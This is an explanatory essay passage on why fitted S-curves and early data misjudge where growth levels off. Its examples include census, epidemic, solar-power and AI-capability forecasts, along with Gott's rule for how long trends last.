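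Resource use per person can level off too. Americans use about a fifth less energy per person than they did at the peak in the 1970s, although they are much richer. A household that has heated every room and bought two cars has less reason to use more energy. New uses can still appear, as air travel and data centres did, so use per person could rise again.

The United Nations projects that the world's population will peak at 10.3 billion. If each person then used as much energy as an American does now, the total would be about 97 terawatts, which is almost five times present use but less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 70 years. It could then stay level, and waste heat would never come close to boiling the oceans.

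Murphy's *Death by Hockey Sticks* also estimates that demand would rise about fivefold if 10 billion people lived like Americans, but calls the idea delusional. He argues that today's consumption is already damaging forests and wildlife, so a plateau five times higher would be far too high. The damage he describes is real and is better evidence of a nearby limit than his calculation about sunlight. But he also extends a curve through a few estimates of the total weight of wild land mammals and suggests that these animals could be nearly gone by 2050. He warns against this kind of extrapolation in *Ruthless Extrapolation*, where the speed of Atlantic crossings, projected forward from the age of aeroplanes, passes the speed of light by 2200.

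## Why early data cannot show where growth will level off

Adding a ceiling to the growth equation rules out impossible forecasts, such as faster-than-light aeroplanes. The forecaster must still estimate how high the ceiling is, and the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about that. Pearl and Reed had 120 years of census data and still set the ceiling for the US population far too low. Sandberg and colleagues argue that all such forecasts share this weakness, because the limit has hardly begun to slow growth when the data end.

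### Curves that coincide until half the ceiling

Early in an S-curve, the braking factor that slows growth per head is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, so the data reveal the growth rate and very little about the brake. Sandberg and colleagues construct a case in which they reveal nothing about it at all:

growth per head = r × min(1, 2 − 2N/L)

L is the ceiling, and "min" means the smaller of the two values in brackets. Until the population reaches half of L, the smaller value is 1 and growth is purely exponential. After that, the factor falls linearly as the population grows, reaching zero at L. The table applies the formula to three populations that start at 1 million, with r at 3 per cent a year.

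| Year | Ceiling of 10 million | Ceiling of 20 million | Ceiling of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| 150 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 46.4 |

The three populations are exactly equal until year 53, when they pass 5 million, so no one could tell them apart before then, even with a perfect daily census. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can in principle distinguish between different values of its parameters. The ceiling in this model is not identifiable from data below half its value.

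Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) distinguish structural problems in estimating a model's parameters, which even unlimited perfect data cannot solve, from practical ones, which more or better data would solve, in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*. The ordinary logistic curve has the practical problem. Its per-capita growth rate falls from the start, so three perfect counts determine the whole curve, but a small error in one of them can make the estimated curve badly wrong.

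The logistic population in the earlier worked example had a ceiling of 10 million and an r of 3 per cent a year. It was 1.000 million at the start, 1.304 million after 10 years and 1.684 million after 20. The next table shows the curve that passes through these three counts, and how the curve changes if the last count is wrong by 1 per cent.

| Last count | Growth per head at the start | Fitted ceiling | Fitted inflection point |
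|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too low | 2.75% | 5.5 million | Year 45 |
| Correct | 2.70% | 10 million | Year 73 |
| 1% too high | 2.66% | 330 million | Year 217 |

All three curves start at nearly the same growth rate, but the highest ceiling is 60 times the lowest. If the last count were 1.1 per cent too high, no logistic curve with a ceiling would fit. Errors of this size matter little once growth has slowed. With counts from years 0, 70 and 140, an error of 1 per cent in the last one gives a ceiling of 9.9 or 10.1 million. Sandberg and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Aidan Daly and others, which similarly found that early data determine only the growth rate, while data from after the inflection point determine only the ceiling.

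Real growth need not slow in the way the logistic formula describes. Marketing textbooks divide the buyers of a new product into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. All the early sales go to the first two groups. If the later groups decide differently, those sales cannot show how many of them will eventually buy. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into a group of 10 per cent and a group of 90 per cent. The epidemics differed in how many people were immune and how long people carried the infection before passing it on. Case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged widely, so any forecast based only on the first 18 days of case numbers would have been the same for both.

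A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve will get a definite ceiling from early data, but the precision comes from the assumption. The forecaster also cannot choose the right curve by seeing which fits best. In 1998 Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated data from known growth curves and found that how well a curve fit was a poor guide to which one had produced the data.

### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too near

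Sandberg and colleagues tested how well a fit to early data estimates a ceiling that could in theory be recovered from that data. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1 per unit of time, sampled it at five evenly spaced moments before the inflection point, and added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each value. They then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which initially treated all values from 0 to 2 as equally likely and then gave more weight to those that explained the data better. Over 500 repeats, the estimate averaged 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate, and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate.

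The second average is less impressive than it looks, because the range from 0 to 2 is centered on the true ceiling of 1, so the method would have given 1.00 with no data at all. The data were also very poor. At three of the five moments, the true value was smaller than the standard deviation of the error. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.19 with the growth rate known and 0.14 with it unknown. If those figures describe the scatter between repeats, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.19 and 0.18 respectively, so knowing the rate removed most of the bias without making a typical forecast more accurate.

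Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it spread. Until the epidemic reached its real inflection point, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the latest data. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a fit that places this point near the latest data also places the ceiling at about twice the current level.

When a logistic population reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate per head has fallen by only a tenth, which a forecaster can easily miss in noisy data. If the curve is logistic, a slowdown large enough to notice therefore means that the population is already a good part of the way to its ceiling. But random errors can also make growth appear to slow when it hasn't. In the table of three counts, an error of 1 per cent in one direction gave a believable ceiling of 5.5 million, but the same error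 in the other direction gave 330 million. A forecaster would probably publish the first figure and discard the second.

A forecaster who fits no curve might also guess that growth will level off at twice the current level. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the ceiling is above the present level y, and assigns a probability of y/x to the ceiling being above any higher level x. The ceiling then has an even chance of being above 2y. Sandberg and colleagues consider 2y a reasonable guess in complete ignorance, but they regularly found true ceilings far higher.

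The COVID-19 pandemic produced many failed forecasts of this kind. Logistic curves fitted the Chinese outbreaks of early 2020 well in retrospect. In April 2020 the data scientist Chris Fotache fitted one to American cases, and he reported on his blog that it fitted very well at first but then stopped working. In July, a peer-reviewed paper by Peipei Wang and colleagues forecast a peak in late October and a final total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Confirmed cases already exceeded 10 million at the start of that month and passed 14.12 million before it ended. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times the forecast.

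Some of these errors arose because governments lifted restrictions and because second and third waves added new S-curves to the first, which a single logistic curve cannot represent. But chance would have made some forecasts too high and others too low, whereas these were consistently too low, even in some papers that explicitly allowed for the difficulty of fitting. Forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil output were also too low.

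### Information from outside the curve

Sandberg and colleagues' simplest remedy is to avoid forecasting from fitted S-curves. They accept that businesses and governments can't always wait for better evidence, and recommend using whatever else is known about the process.

An independent figure for the ceiling helps most. If a forecaster knows that the population in the three-count example will level off at 10 million, the same error of 1 per cent in the last count moves the inflection point only to year 72 or year 75, instead of year 45 or year 217. For an epidemic, the number of inhabitants is an upper limit. A lower figure comes from R₀, the number of people whom each patient infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model, new infections start to decline when the number of people infected reaches

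P × (1 − 1/R₀)

where P is the population. In a country of 10 million, that is 6.7 million people if R₀ is 3, and 3.3 million if it is 1.5. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, when the answer would be most useful, nobody knows R₀ well. The formula also assumes that everyone mixes at random, and infections continue for some time after the turning point, much as a growing herd overshoots its food supply. People may also stay at home because of the forecast, and so prevent it from coming true.

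A forecaster who knows what slows growth may not need to know the ceiling in advance. If growth slows symmetrically, the upper half of the curve is a rotated copy of the lower half, so data up to the inflection point are enough to predict the rest. The forecaster needs a good reason to assume this symmetry, and a good fit to the lower half isn't enough. Gause had a good reason in the case of yeast because he had measured how alcohol slowed its budding.

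More data help only if they are the right kind. Sharp and colleagues list extra observations, smaller errors and existing knowledge of the parameters as ways to solve the practical problem. In the three-count example, the first 20 years would give a useful ceiling only if the errors were far below 1 per cent, while counts from later years would give one despite the errors. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, recommend another standard method for epidemics, averaging several forecasts, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. They add that averaging works better when the models' errors are not closely related. The average of ten logistic curves fitted to the same early cases would tend to be too low, because all ten curves would.

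In 1994 the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis and his co-author Alain Debecker published tables of the uncertainty in a fitted ceiling, based on about 35,000 logistic fits to simulated data. A user looks up the uncertainty from the size of the errors in the data and the share of the curve that the data cover. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the fitted value nine times out of ten. The tables assume that the process is logistic. They are useful for a process that has clearly begun to slow, but circular for one that is still accelerating, because the forecaster must know the ceiling to say what share of the curve the data cover. The same circularity affects a rule from the early pandemic, which held that forecasts become reliable once cases reach a third of their final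 number.

Another remedy is to treat a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. Modis suggested fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound when the brake on growth strengthens in proportion to size or faster. They would treat it as an upper bound when they expect the brake to act strongly at small sizes.

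With error-free data, a fitted ceiling can be too low or too high, depending on how growth slows. Suppose the true ceiling is 10 million and a forecaster draws a straight line through the growth rates per head at 1 million and 3 million. If the population follows a Gompertz curve, in which the growth rate per head falls steeply at small sizes, the line reaches zero at about 5 million, so the estimate is a lower bound. If it follows a theta-logistic curve with θ = 2, in which most of the slowdown comes later, the line reaches zero at about 26 million. That estimate is far too high, and treating it as a lower bound would increase the error. With noisy data, the tendency to put the ceiling near twice the current level may outweigh this effect. Treating the estimate as a lower bound is therefore a sensible correction for a known bias, but a forecaster who suspects that growth will stop abruptly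 should not rely on it.

### Plateaus forecast too early

Forecasting a plateau too early is the opposite mistake to hockey-stick extrapolation, and official bodies have made it for years at a time. A well-known case is the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power. The agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024, but the world reached that figure in early 2015. The 2012 edition projected that capacity would rise from 67 gigawatts in 2011 to about 600 in 2035, but it reached that level around the end of 2019, some 15 years early.

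The forecast rise from 67 to 600 gigawatts in 24 years required average additions of 22 gigawatts a year, although the world had added about 30 in 2011 alone. In its 2017 edition, the agency expected additions to average just over 70 gigawatts a year until 2040, about what the world had added in 2016. By 2024 the world was adding more than 500 a year. The total reaches its inflection point when yearly additions stop rising, so the agency was repeatedly placing that point at about the time of writing. A badly fitted logistic curve produces the same error, although the agency used a detailed model of the energy system.

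In the agency's defence, it based these scenarios on existing and announced policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. Yearly additions also barely rose in 2012 and 2018, which might have looked like the start of a plateau. But the scenarios gave too little weight to an already well-known feedback. Each doubling of the number of panels ever made has cut their price by roughly a fifth, and lower prices have led people to install more. Extending the percentage growth would have given much better forecasts over those years, though that method would eventually predict more panels than the planet has room for.

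*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks these projections second in a list of forecasts that predicted the flattening of an S-curve too early. A forecast about artificial intelligence comes first, and the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would soon begin to flatten come third.

That forecast used data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the data for 15 leading models and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, and GPT-5, released two months later, had a task length of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must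 have been about four and a half hours or less. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts that model's task length at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the bottom of the range was above the ceiling. In May METR added a still stronger model and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Ge and colleagues had presented the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast, and their second model stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rejects logistic fits because small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's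 time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times could change the task lengths considerably but moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

### Underestimating growth by eye

People who extend an exponential series without a formula also tend to guess too low. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, described as a pollution index for five successive years, and asked them to estimate the index five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the latest increase of 93 gets 613. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

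Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 that showing people more points from the series did not help either. The problem therefore differs from curve fitting, where later data eventually give the right answer. Outside the laboratory, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that households that underestimated compound interest borrowed more and saved less. In 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think of the early spread of the coronavirus as linear, and that correcting this increased their support for social distancing.

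In these experiments, exponential growth is the correct answer by definition. Outside the laboratory, a low guess can prove accurate because growth slows. In 1970, someone who underestimated the effect of 2 per cent annual growth on the world's population might have come closer to the actual figure for 2020 than someone who calculated it correctly. The bias is most harmful when growth continues for several more doublings, as in the first weeks of an epidemic, when a delay of a few days can double the number of patients.

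### Will a trend last as long again?

If early data do not show when growth will slow, a forecaster needs a default assumption. For trends that nobody understands, Alexander proposes expecting them to last about as long again as they already have. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of this rule in 1993.

It follows from assuming that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the life of the trend. Suppose the trend has lasted a years. It will end within the next s years if more than a/(a + s) of its life has already passed. For a random moment, the probability of that is

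s / (a + s)

A trend that is 20 years old has a 5 per cent chance of ending within a year, an even chance of ending within 20 years, and an 83 per cent chance of ending within a century. Alexander's example is the rapid improvement of AI, which he dates from 2019. That trend is seven years old, so it has a 2/9, or 22 per cent, chance of ending within two years. The median trend continues for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander says this is true "on average", but under this assumption the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

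Under the rule, a plateau next year is unlikely unless there is a particular reason to expect one, and a young trend is also unlikely to continue for many times its present age.

Sandberg and colleagues accept the rule for estimating the date of an inflection point, provided the forecaster knows when growth began, but they advise caution and cite critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves. They also warn against using the same reasoning for the height of a curve. A growing population spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so an observer who arrives at random is unlikely to find it halfway up.

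When growth is exponential, a forecast based on how long it has lasted differs greatly from one based on the level it has reached. The town that grows by 2 per cent a year has about 1 million inhabitants after 350 years. If it keeps growing at that rate for another 350 years, it will have about 1 billion. If it levels off at twice its current size, which Sandberg and colleagues consider a reasonable guess for an unknown ceiling, it will have 2 million. Both figures are supposed to require no assumptions, yet one is 500 times the other. A forecaster has to know something about the town to decide whether its age or its size is the better guide.

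The starting date also affects the answer. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for the AI trend, which would lower the 22 per cent to 18. For older trends the choice can matter much more. By 1960 the growth rate of the world's population had been rising since at least 1800, and especially fast since 1950. The rise ended in 1962–63. Counting from 1800 gives a 2 per cent chance that it would end within three years of 1960, while counting from 1950 gives 23 per cent.

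One such case doesn't refute the rule, since events with a 2 per cent probability do happen, and any trend looks durable just before it ends. A fair test would apply the rule to many trends at randomly chosen dates. The rule assumes that the observer encounters a trend at a random moment, but people usually start to discuss a trend once it has become conspicuous, which may be late in its life. The rule also fails when the observer knows the usual lifespan, as with a woman of 90, whom nobody expects to live to 180.

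Alexander recognises this, and recommends the rule only when the forecaster can't model the process. He thinks that anyone who predicts a plateau should either supply such a model or explain why the rule doesn't apply. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* instead says that anyone who models growth should include the resources that feed it and how fast they are running out. A forecaster can meet both demands by including a measured limit, such as the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth, without trying to infer one from the curve. In 1963 the reindeer herd on St Matthew Island had been growing for 19 years, so the rule gave only a 5 per cent chance that growth would end within a year. Anyone who had measured the lichen that summer would have put the chance much higher.
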